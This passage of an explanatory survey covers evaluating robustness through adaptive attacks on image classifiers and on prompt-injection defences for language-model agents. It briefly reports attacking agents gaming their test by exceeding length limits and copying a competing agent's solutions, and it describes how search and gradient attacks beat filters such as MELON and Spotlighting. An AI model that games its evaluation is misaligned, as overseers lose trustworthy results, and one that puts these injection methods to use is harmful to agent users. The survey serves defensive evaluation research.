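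Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, with noise of about the same size as the budget. They kept cross-entropy as the loss because only the search needed fixing. The attack takes about two million evaluations of the network per image, so an evaluator in a hurry would not have run it. It reduced accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-Winners-Take-All keeps over 40% accuracy at this budget, so adding k-Winners-Take-All removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

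### The Odds are Odd

The Odds are Odd is a detector based on the assumption that adversarial examples are more sensitive to random noise than ordinary images. If the model predicts class $y$, the detector measures how far the lead of $y$ over each other class $i$ falls, on average, when it adds noise $\delta$:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big].$$

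It rejects the image if the fall is too large for any class. Some invented numbers show why this catches the usual attacks:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| PGD example | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Example with the smallest possible change | 0.5 | −6 | 6.5 |

PGD and attacks that look for the smallest change both leave traces that ordinary images do not have. PGD keeps increasing the loss, so the model becomes abnormally confident in the wrong answer. A smallest-change attack stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily moves the image back across it.

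The designers accounted for the randomness by combining PGD with EOT, which made the adversarial examples resist noise, but detection remained high. PGD was still maximising confidence, and excessive confidence was one of the things that triggered the detector. EOT made the loss easier to optimise, but the problem was that the loss was inconsistent with the goal of fooling both the classifier and the detector.

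Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for an altered image whose logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise, and 10% when it used ten. After they averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake. The designers had claimed a 71.4% detection rate at the same budget of 8/255.

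Matching logits would probably not work if the detector were attached to an adversarially trained network, because it is hard to make such a network produce the logits of a different class. Tramèr and colleagues leave it to the reader to find an attack on that combination.

### Fixed attacks in tests of privacy

Some fields that test defences by attacking them still rely on fixed attacks. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face-recognition model tries to reconstruct recognisable pictures of the people in its training data. Researchers often test defences against model inversion with one standard attack at its published settings.

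In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) made two simple changes to that attack, replacing its loss function and making its initial learning rate ten times larger. For each of 13 models on two sets of celebrity photographs, they then took the strongest result from the standard attack and two altered versions. This can't give a lower result than the standard attack alone, but it gave a higher one in 25 of 26 cases. On one of the datasets, FaceScrub, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59 for every model except one, which had been deliberately made less robust for research and is not a practical defence.

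The table shows the share of FaceScrub reconstructions that a separate face classifier matched to the right person. The last column covers the same images as the first column, but uses an adversarially trained classifier to identify them.

| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks | Standard attack, other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
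| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training, larger budget | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |

NegLS seemed to prevent nearly nine reconstructions in ten, but it lost most of this protection under the altered attacks. Trap-MID leaked more under those attacks than a model with no defence had leaked under the standard one. On the other dataset, the altered attacks raised NegLS's leakage only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Smith and colleagues applied the same few changes to every defence instead of designing an attack for each, so a more careful attacker might recover more.

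The choice of judge adds uncertainty that tests of image classifiers don't have. Whether a blurry face is recognisable is a matter of opinion, and two judges gave 43.0% and 90.1% for the same pictures. The second judge was stricter than the first on the undefended model and far more lenient on the adversarially trained one. Smith and colleagues don't treat either judge as the truth. The score can therefore be too high or too low, even though a stronger attack can only add reconstructions.

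### Searching for an attack by program

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. But a program might still be able to choose a different attack for each defence, which looks feasible because they found that known tools were enough.

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, built a tool that searches for adaptive attacks automatically. It first tries to make the model easier to attack, by removing layers or by using BPDA to replace their gradients. It then tests combinations of attack algorithm, loss function and settings on a small sample of images, and retests the best ones on larger samples. After finding one good attack, it searches for another that works on the images the first failed on, and repeats this for the images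 that remain. An altered image counts as a success only if it fools the original model.

On 24 defended models, this search clearly beat AutoAttack on 10, finding adversarial examples for a further 3 to 51 images in every hundred. On the rest it did about as well. For three defences that people had also attacked by hand, accuracy was as follows. (Two of them are detectors, for which the figures allow for rejected images.)

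| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector based on calibrated confidence | 77.6% | 26.9% | 31.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 5.4% | 2.3% | 0.16% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0% |

The search found a stronger attack on the first detector than the designers' own. On the other two defences, which are among Tramèr and colleagues' thirteen, its attacks were nearly as strong as those designed by hand. For k-Winners-Take-All, Yao and colleagues had removed the method behind the successful manual attack from the toolbox, to test whether the program could find another attack that worked.

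They also ran the search on k-Winners-Take-All at the smaller perturbation budget of 4/255. When each attack was allowed at most 3 seconds per image, as usual, the defence kept 63.6% accuracy, barely below the 64.9% it kept under AutoAttack. When the limit was 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.7%. An evaluator who stopped after the shorter search would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 45.9 points, despite using an automated search for adaptive attacks.

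The search lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.08 points on five leading adversarially trained networks. Yao and colleagues note that the attacks it found there were all variations of one method, so the range of attacks available to it may have been too narrow. But later work has not overturned the result. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and describes a persistent cycle in which adaptive attacks break new proposals, but it still counts adversarial training as robust in practice.

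The search that Yao and colleagues built can only use parts that people have already given it. In 2021 they thought that inventing new kinds of attack could not be automated, and they did not claim to have replaced the expert.

### Language models as attackers

A language model that can read a defence's code and write its own programs is not limited to a fixed set of attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well such agents break image defences. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 on sufficiently different defences with public code. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 versions of published defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse.

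Each agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and it counted as breaking the defence if it cut accuracy to less than half its original level. This threshold is demanding, since a fall from 90% to 46% does not count. In the first version of the paper, the best agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences, or about 21%. In the published version a few months later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported 30% for Claude Opus 4 and 37% for an ensemble of agents. The ensemble broke 87% of the course exercises.

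Much of the difficulty had little to do with robustness. The agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked in stages:

| Stage | Real defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through it | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures happened before the agent had anything to attack. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Obfuscated gradients caused some of the later failures. When an agent had a gradient but following it did not produce a successful attack, the agent never found the right repair, even though the standard repairs had been public for years. In one case, the agent replaced a difficult step with an invented gradient that just added up the pixel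 values.

These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, and they rose from 21% to 37% between two versions of the same paper, so they are poor evidence of what agents can do now.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had agents improve the attack algorithms themselves, specifically white-box attacks that search for text to add to a language model's input. The agents started with a library of 33 published methods and their results. In each of about a hundred rounds, an agent proposed a new method, programmed it, tested it with a fixed amount of computation, and used the result to plan the next one. The researchers then tested the methods on cases the agents had not seen.

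One target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a language model trained to resist prompt injection. The best earlier method succeeded in 82% of 50 tests, even after an automatic search for good settings. The best method from each of two of the agents succeeded in all 50. Anyone who evaluated the model with only the earlier methods would have thought it resisted about one attack in six.

This result has limited relevance to tailoring attacks, because the agents had developed the winning methods on three unrelated models, with random text as the goal, and had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection. They had produced a better general search method, much as AutoAttack improved on plain PGD. A separate experiment comes closer to automating an adaptive attack, because the agent worked on the target itself, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. The best new method succeeded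 on 80% of 40 unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. An earlier version of the paper reported 40% and at most 10%, respectively. These large changes suggest that the test conditions matter as much as the methods.

The agents mostly combined existing methods and adjusted their settings, and rarely produced genuinely new ideas. Tramèr and colleagues had also needed only known techniques. When Claude Opus 4.6 started with only one earlier method and internet access, its best loss was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the whole library. These results suggest that a defence that takes a new idea to break might survive agents like these and still fall to a person, though Panfilov and colleagues think their set-up, which allowed only complete attack runs, may have held the agents back.

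Agents also need supervision. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it started to exploit the test, for example by exceeding the permitted length of the added text and trying many random seeds. Its score improved greatly on the development case but not on unseen cases. Another agent looked at a competing agent's solutions on the same computers and tried to build on them, and the researchers had to stop the run. An evaluator who lets an agent attack a defence therefore needs a separate program to check the results. The people who attacked Ensemble everything everywhere also found that they needed one, after they exceeded their own budget.

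*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), which applies the same kind of research loop to commercial AI agents, uses such a separation. The attacking system looks for weaknesses on one set of tasks, and the researchers then freeze what it has learned. It gets one attempt at each task in another set, without feedback. This guards against lucky or gamed successes, but the resulting success rate doesn't measure what an attacker could achieve with repeated attempts.

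*Claudini* proposes automated research of this kind as the "minimum bar" for evaluating defences, and some designers have begun to use automated adaptive attacks. In *APEX* (2026), a paper that proposes a defence for language-model agents, another model writes attacks against each defence in the comparison and improves them using feedback from that defence. Unlike AutoAttack, this tailors the attacks to each defence. But the attacks come from three existing tools and a single attacking model, and the evaluators stop adapting each attack before they replay it for the final score. If these attacks fail, a better model or a longer search might still succeed, as Yao and colleagues' search did when they gave it 30 seconds.

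## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

Later attacks exposed the errors in the evaluations described so far by searching the same set of allowed changes more thoroughly. A model can also fail under a kind of change that the evaluation never allowed, and no better search of the original set would reveal this. The low-frequency changes that defeated diffusion purifiers were partly of this sort, since they could exceed the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. Even if we knew a model's exact robust accuracy at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, we would not know how it handles a slight rotation or a large change to a few pixels.

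### How the norms overlap

For any change $\delta$ to an image with $n$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $n = 3072$ and $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4. Suppose a network is robust at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255, or about 0.031. By the left-hand inequality, every change with an $\ell_2$ size of up to 0.031 stays within the $\ell_\infty$ limit, so the network withstands it. The guarantee doesn't extend to larger $\ell_2$ sizes, because changing a single value by slightly more than 0.031 exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ limit. A common $\ell_2$ limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is 16 times as large, and an attacker can use all of it to change one value by 0.5.

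But the $\ell_\infty$ region also extends far beyond the $\ell_2$ one, since its corners are at the $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74 computed earlier. Robustness within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.5 therefore guarantees $\ell_\infty$ robustness only up to $0.5/55.4$, or about 2.3/255.

A third norm, $\ell_1$, adds up the sizes of all the changes. An $\ell_1$ budget of 2000/255, about 7.8, is enough to move seven values from 0 to 1. The table shows how much the choice of norm matters by giving the largest shift an attacker can cause in two linear scores. The first score is the earlier example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and the second depends on a single pixel value, with a weight of 1.

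| Score | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_1$, 2000/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 weights of size 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| One weight of size 1 | 0.03 | 0.5 | Up to 1 |

The score that spreads its weight over many pixels is more vulnerable under $\ell_\infty$ but safer under the other two norms. Training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks could therefore push a model towards features that an $\ell_1$ attacker can easily change.

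### Training on one kind of change

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far robustness carries over. They adversarially trained each network against one kind of change, using 100 ImageNet classes, then attacked it with 32 combinations of kind and strength. Besides attacks limited by the three norms, they used elastic attacks, which bend the picture by shifting its pixels smoothly, and attacks on the picture's JPEG encoding. Training on strong elastic changes generally raised accuracy under strong elastic attacks but lowered it under every other kind.

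Whether robustness appears to carry over depends partly on the range of attack strengths tested. When Kang and colleagues left out the weaker elastic attacks, training on other kinds of attack seemed to give almost no protection against elastic changes, but when they included those weaker attacks, it clearly gave some.

A follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), tested networks on six kinds of change they had not been trained on: $\ell_1$, elastic and JPEG changes, simulated fog and snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. For each kind, a network's score is the sum of its accuracies at six strengths, as a percentage of the sum of the best accuracies achieved by training on that kind. A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained on that kind of change. The unforeseen score is the average over the six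 kinds.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | $\ell_\infty$ score | Unforeseen score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255, and $\ell_2$, 9.4 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 50.8 |

Some robustness carries over, since even mild $\ell_\infty$ training triples the unforeseen score. But raising the training budget from 4/255 to 16/255 improves the $\ell_\infty$ score by 17 points and lowers the unforeseen score by about five. Anyone who tested only with $\ell_\infty$ attacks would pick the network that is less robust to unforeseen changes. Robustness from training on $\ell_2$ changes carried over better, and adding $\ell_\infty$ changes doubled the computation for almost no gain.

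Methods other than adversarial training can also help. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of the training images, raised an ordinary network's unforeseen score from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. The choice of network also matters. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 configurations trained with $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255, testing them on other norms and on common corruptions such as blur. Convolutional networks first trained on large labelled datasets often did best, although attention-based designs were more popular.

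Text classifiers behave similarly. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a spam filter trained on some of the tricks spammers use to disguise words. On unseen tricks from the same families, it came within 2.3 points of a filter trained on all of them. Its protection against other families, such as character-encoding tricks, was much weaker and less consistent.

### A case where no classifier can have both

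Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that some pairs of threats force a trade-off. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. An input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which usually equals $y$, and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1, \dots, x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta,\, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 3072$, each weak feature has a mean of $\pm 0.036$ and is nearly pure noise, but the sign of their sum gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. A classifier can rely on either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones.

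An attacker with an $\ell_1$ budget of 2 can flip $x_0$ and leave the rest alone. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$ can shift every weak feature so that together they look like the opposite class. Now compare two altered inputs:

- an input of class $+1$ whose weak features the $\ell_\infty$ attacker has shifted;
- an input of class $-1$ whose strong feature the $\ell_1$ attacker has flipped.

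In both, the strong feature points to $+1$ and the weak ones to $-1$. The two have exactly the same distribution, so a classifier answers $+1$ equally often on both, and each such answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes swapped. It follows that

$$\text{accuracy under } \ell_\infty + \text{accuracy under } \ell_1 \;\le\; 1.$$

A classifier that always answers $+1$ gets 50% on each, and no classifier has a better average. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly as strict bound for $\ell_\infty$ changes combined with small rotations and shifts. They point out that real data is much more complicated than this example, so the theorem does not show that the same trade-off is unavoidable for photographs.

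### Training on several kinds at once

The trade-off was milder on CIFAR-10. These results are for 1,000 test images, with budgets of $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 and $\ell_1$ 2000/255. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under both kinds of attack.

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
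| $\ell_\infty$ only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Whichever attack is worse for each image | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Robustness carries over unevenly. Training on $\ell_1$ changes gave considerable robustness to $\ell_\infty$ changes, but training on $\ell_\infty$ changes did little against $\ell_1$ ones. Training on both gave the best union accuracy, though accuracy was about five points lower on $\ell_\infty$ changes and four points lower on $\ell_1$ changes than for models trained on that kind alone.

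Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one kind of change per image. Tramèr and Boneh also let the attacker mix two kinds, using part of the budget for each. A network trained on both $\ell_\infty$ changes and rotations with shifts had a union accuracy of 65.7%, which fell to 56.0% under mixtures. Mixing $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes had less effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. That fits a calculation for linear classifiers, where a mixture of two norms moves the output by a weighted average of the amounts each would move it alone, which cannot exceed the larger amount.

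Robustness carried over less well on handwritten digits, partly because of gradient masking. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 2, a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to 0.3 kept 14.0% accuracy under Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, and 11.3% under all the $\ell_2$ attacks together. Under PGD alone it kept 78.1%, more than the 74.7% kept by a network trained on $\ell_2$ attacks, so in that test robustness seemed to have carried over completely.

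The cause was in the first layer, whose dominant filters output zero until a pixel value passes 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black background with a value of 0, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker cannot raise them enough to activate a filter. An $\ell_2$ attacker can do so for a few pixels, but cannot use the filters' gradient to find which ones to raise, because it is zero below the threshold. Networks trained on all three norms learned the same kind of thresholding, and the best of them had a union accuracy of 52.4%. Checking for carry-over therefore requires a strong search for each new kind of change, or masking may make a model's robustness look more general than it is.

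### Averages and worst cases

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ranked 16 CIFAR-10 networks under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. The attacks included colour shifts, elastic and other spatial changes, and changes limited by LPIPS, a neural-network distance designed to imitate human judgements of similarity. As in the earlier ImageNet tests, they expressed a network's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a specialist trained on that attack.

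The best average score was 67.76, for a network trained on three norms with extra data. A network trained only on $\ell_2$ changes scored 65.44. But when Dai and colleagues scored each network by its worst result across the 180 attacks, the best score was 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, that network classified at most 3.3% of images correctly under its worst attack. A program that labeled every image a cat would be right 10% of the time under any attack, so its worst-case score would be higher than that of any network tested.

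Part of this failure comes from larger budgets. Attack strengths went up to $\ell_\infty$ 0.1 and $\ell_2$ 2.5, three to five times what the networks had trained on, and dividing by the specialist's accuracy only partly corrects for this. The kind of change also mattered. Spatial changes were generally the hardest, and the networks' best average score against elastic attacks was 38.48.

Improving the average did not reliably improve the worst case. In further experiments, extra synthetic training images raised the average score but mostly left the worst-case score unchanged or lower. Longer training also raised the average, but the worst-case score fell. An untrained network guesses more or less at random, so it already has about 10% accuracy under any attack, and training then makes it vulnerable to particular changes. The three networks with the best worst-case scores also had the lowest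 accuracy on unaltered images, around 72%.

More recent results show the same pattern. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) includes a CIFAR-10 network that averages about 44% accuracy over 12 kinds of attack but has a union accuracy of about 0.1%. For the three norms alone, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports a union accuracy of 39.65% on 100 ImageNet classes, up from 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods. The new method's accuracy on unaltered images is 73.58%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, its union accuracy is 18.23%. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reviews several approaches, including training on many threats and combining networks, and describes their gains as still limited.

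### Should a defence answer for changes outside its threat model?

Fooling a model with a rotated picture does not refute a claim that it is robust at $\ell_\infty$ 8/255. Tramèr and Boneh defend Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network on these grounds. They argue that it did what its designers had trained it to do, although others had called it overfitted because it did badly under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Athalye and colleagues note that invisible changes outside the threat model can often fool a model easily, but only an attack within the threat model shows that the original claim was false.

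Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. These advertisers have no reason to keep their changes within a norm limit or to reuse an earlier kind of change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise cautions that a norm ball, the set of changes up to a fixed size, does not fully capture what people see as similar.

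The objection is right that a change outside the budget does not disprove a claim about changes inside it. But someone who deploys a spam filter cannot choose how spammers disguise their messages, and gets little use from a correct claim about the wrong set of changes. In that case, the threat model should be based on what the expected attackers can do, even if that is harder to write down than a norm.

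It may be impossible to list every kind of change that a model should withstand. Dai and colleagues point out that infinitely many kinds of change leave a picture's class visibly the same, and that a designer may know how to describe only some of them. A proof of robustness has the same limit, because it covers only the changes specified in it. Testing a model on kinds of change left out of its training gives some idea of how it will cope with new ones, if they resemble those in the test. This works only if designers don't train on the test attacks, so Kang and colleagues ask them not to train on the six in their test.

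## Does the same problem arise with language models?

The same problem arises with language models, and attack scores are even harder to interpret for text than for images. There is no agreed measure of how far apart two messages are, so a perturbation budget usually doesn't limit someone attacking a language model. In the threat model for a prompt injection, the attacker controls specified text, such as the body of an email that the model will read, and may write anything there.

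### Searching through text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD can follow the gradient by changing a pixel slightly, but an attacker can only replace one token with another. With a list of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 has $10^{100}$ possible values. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack, uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and then runs the model on the candidates to see which works best. Nasr and colleagues point out that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 runs each, or 256,000 runs, to choose 20 tokens.

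Even then, the gradient may contribute little. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model with no defence, using the AgentDojo test suite. In AgentDojo, a language-model agent does office tasks with tools such as email, and a program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. On two of the suite's four sets of tasks, GCG succeeded in about 25% of cases, compared with about 33% when it chose replacement tokens at random instead of following the gradient. If gradients are a poor guide, a failed gradient attack is very weak evidence that a model is robust, whether or not a defence has obscured the gradients.

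Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box search, succeeded 45.2% of the time across all four sets of tasks, compared with 24.1% for GCG. In TAP, one language model writes candidate attacks and develops the most promising ones based on the target's responses. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's instability at limited compute budgets, so longer runs might narrow it. With images, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning sign of masked gradients. On text, this can happen with no defence at all, so it is much weaker evidence of masking.

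TAP did much worse against GPT-5, succeeding only 4.7% of the time. But for 30% of the tasks, at least one of four separate runs succeeded, so the measured success rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Injections built with GCG on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a transfer attack from a small open model is a poor test of a large commercial one.

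A search that learns from its results can also fail because every attempt gets the same result. *RAISED* (2026) describes a method of training agents to resist prompt injection. It reports an adaptive attack on the trained model that had no signal to learn from, much like PGD on the staircase function, where every direction looks flat. *RAISED* states that a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims robustness only to static attacks.

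### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, against static lists of known attacks or general-purpose attacks with small budgets. The defences were of four kinds:

- Prompting defences add instructions or markers to what the model reads. They were Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO.
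- Training defences adjust the model on examples of attacks. They were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. They were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that an attack should disturb. They were Data Sentinel and MELON.

For each of the twelve defences, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four kinds: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search and human attackers. They used a gradient method on only one defence, because they consider such methods still unreliable on text. The reinforcement learning attacks trained a model on the results of its own attempts. In the search attacks, a language model rewrote earlier attempts using feedback from the target, for up to 800 queries.

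| Defence | Success of static attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% |
| MELON, with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% |

The other defences did no better. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every test against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded at least 90% of the time against three other filters. PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

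Knowing the defence made MELON easier to attack. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. On one open model, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no description of MELON. With a description, it succeeded 95% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the training defences to that of image classifiers trained on weak attacks such as FGSM. A language model trained on known attacks seems to learn to handle only those attacks.

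GPT-5 Mini, the newest model in their main comparison, was harder to break. Without any defence, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks, compared with 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The success rate on GPT-5 Mini was 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues believe that more computation would raise these figures too, but they did not test this. The search ran only once per task and its results vary a lot between runs, so the lower rates may be due to the defences or to chance.

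### People and programs

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It had 40 challenges, each combining a task, a model and sometimes a defence, and the participants beat every one. On 29 scenarios where the search was also tried, it succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%.

That comparison is between one run of a program and up to several hundred people. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was roughly as good as a dedicated competitor, and part of the crowd's advantage came from the number and variety of its attempts. The crowd's combined result is still relevant because a deployed system may also face many attackers.

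In one competition, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, and 0.4% of their submissions succeeded when MELON defended it, compared with 11.1% without MELON. An evaluator could report the 0.4% rate, or report that the defence failed because some attacks succeeded. The rate per submission also depends on who takes part and how often they repeat a bad idea. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard and 9.3% without it, but this difference is little evidence that PromptGuard helped the attackers.

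### When every defence looks good

Several groups have since measured the gap between static and adaptive attacks under more uniform conditions. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang et al., 2026) reports the success rates of the strongest static attack and the strongest adaptive attack against each defence on Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, these rates were 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the adaptive average was 11.5 points higher. The static rates were measured on 420 cases and the adaptive rates on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, because running adaptive attacks on all the cases would have taken too many resources. Some of the increase could therefore come from the choice of cases.

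He and colleagues also propose their own defence, which trains the agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time against it. Adaptive attacks are a better test than a static list, but the result is still only an upper bound on the defence's robustness, and nobody outside the team designed an attack specifically for it.

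In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites injections over six rounds, based only on which earlier ones succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0%, and against another filter, DataFilter, from 12.6% to 33.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it raised the rate against PIGuard only to 4.6%. These figures are much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models and tasks differ, and six rounds is also a smaller search. AutoDojo's rates are best read as minimum estimates of what an attacker could achieve.

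AutoDojo also did worse than the static attack against some weak defences, because its designers required each new injection to differ from the ones it started with. An evaluator should count a case as a failure of the defence if either attack succeeds, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for images.

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence installed. Any defence tested on that model with that attack would appear to work, even one that did nothing. Nasr and colleagues got the same kind of result on GPT-5 Mini, where the static attack never succeeded on the undefended model and the search succeeded on 75% of tasks. An evaluator can detect this problem by first running the attack on the undefended model. If the attack already fails there, it cannot measure what the defence adds.

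The problem has grown as models have improved. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports that the leading models have saturated the static benchmarks since autumn 2025, meaning the attacks hardly ever succeed. The models have also nearly saturated a public arena where people compete to write injections.

Newer tests with harder tasks still find weaknesses. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPI*, turned three demanding benchmarks of agents' ordinary abilities into tests of prompt injection. An attacking model had up to 12 rounds to revise each injection. These are results on one of the benchmarks, AppWorld, where agents use simulated consumer apps:

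| Defence | Attack success | Task score without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8% | 73.6% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0% | 80.4% |
| MELON | 35.4% | 65.1% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7% | 77.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign (on a different base model) | 2.1% | 22.9% |

None of the eight defences tested was both secure and useful, including two that by design restrict what an agent may do. Meta-SecAlign looks very secure in this table, but it could hardly do the tasks. An agent that rarely uses its tools correctly will rarely use them for an attacker either.

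On AppWorld, the two prompting defences, Sandwiching and Spotlighting, cut the success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack by at least half, whereas Nasr and colleagues' attack had beaten both more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues' attack had 12 rounds and Nasr and colleagues' had 800 queries, so these defences may mainly make successful injections take longer to find. AppWorld had only about 50 attacks, so the difference between the two defences amounts to two cases.

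Wang and colleagues also tested newer models without defences. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 resisted better than the others, but attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time. The success rate also depended on which model wrote the attacks. Attacks by the GPT model succeeded only 29% of the time, while those by DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude models succeeded at least 50%. The GPT model often refused to write injections, so an evaluator who used only that model could have mistaken its refusals for the target's robustness.

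### Refusing more and being harder to break

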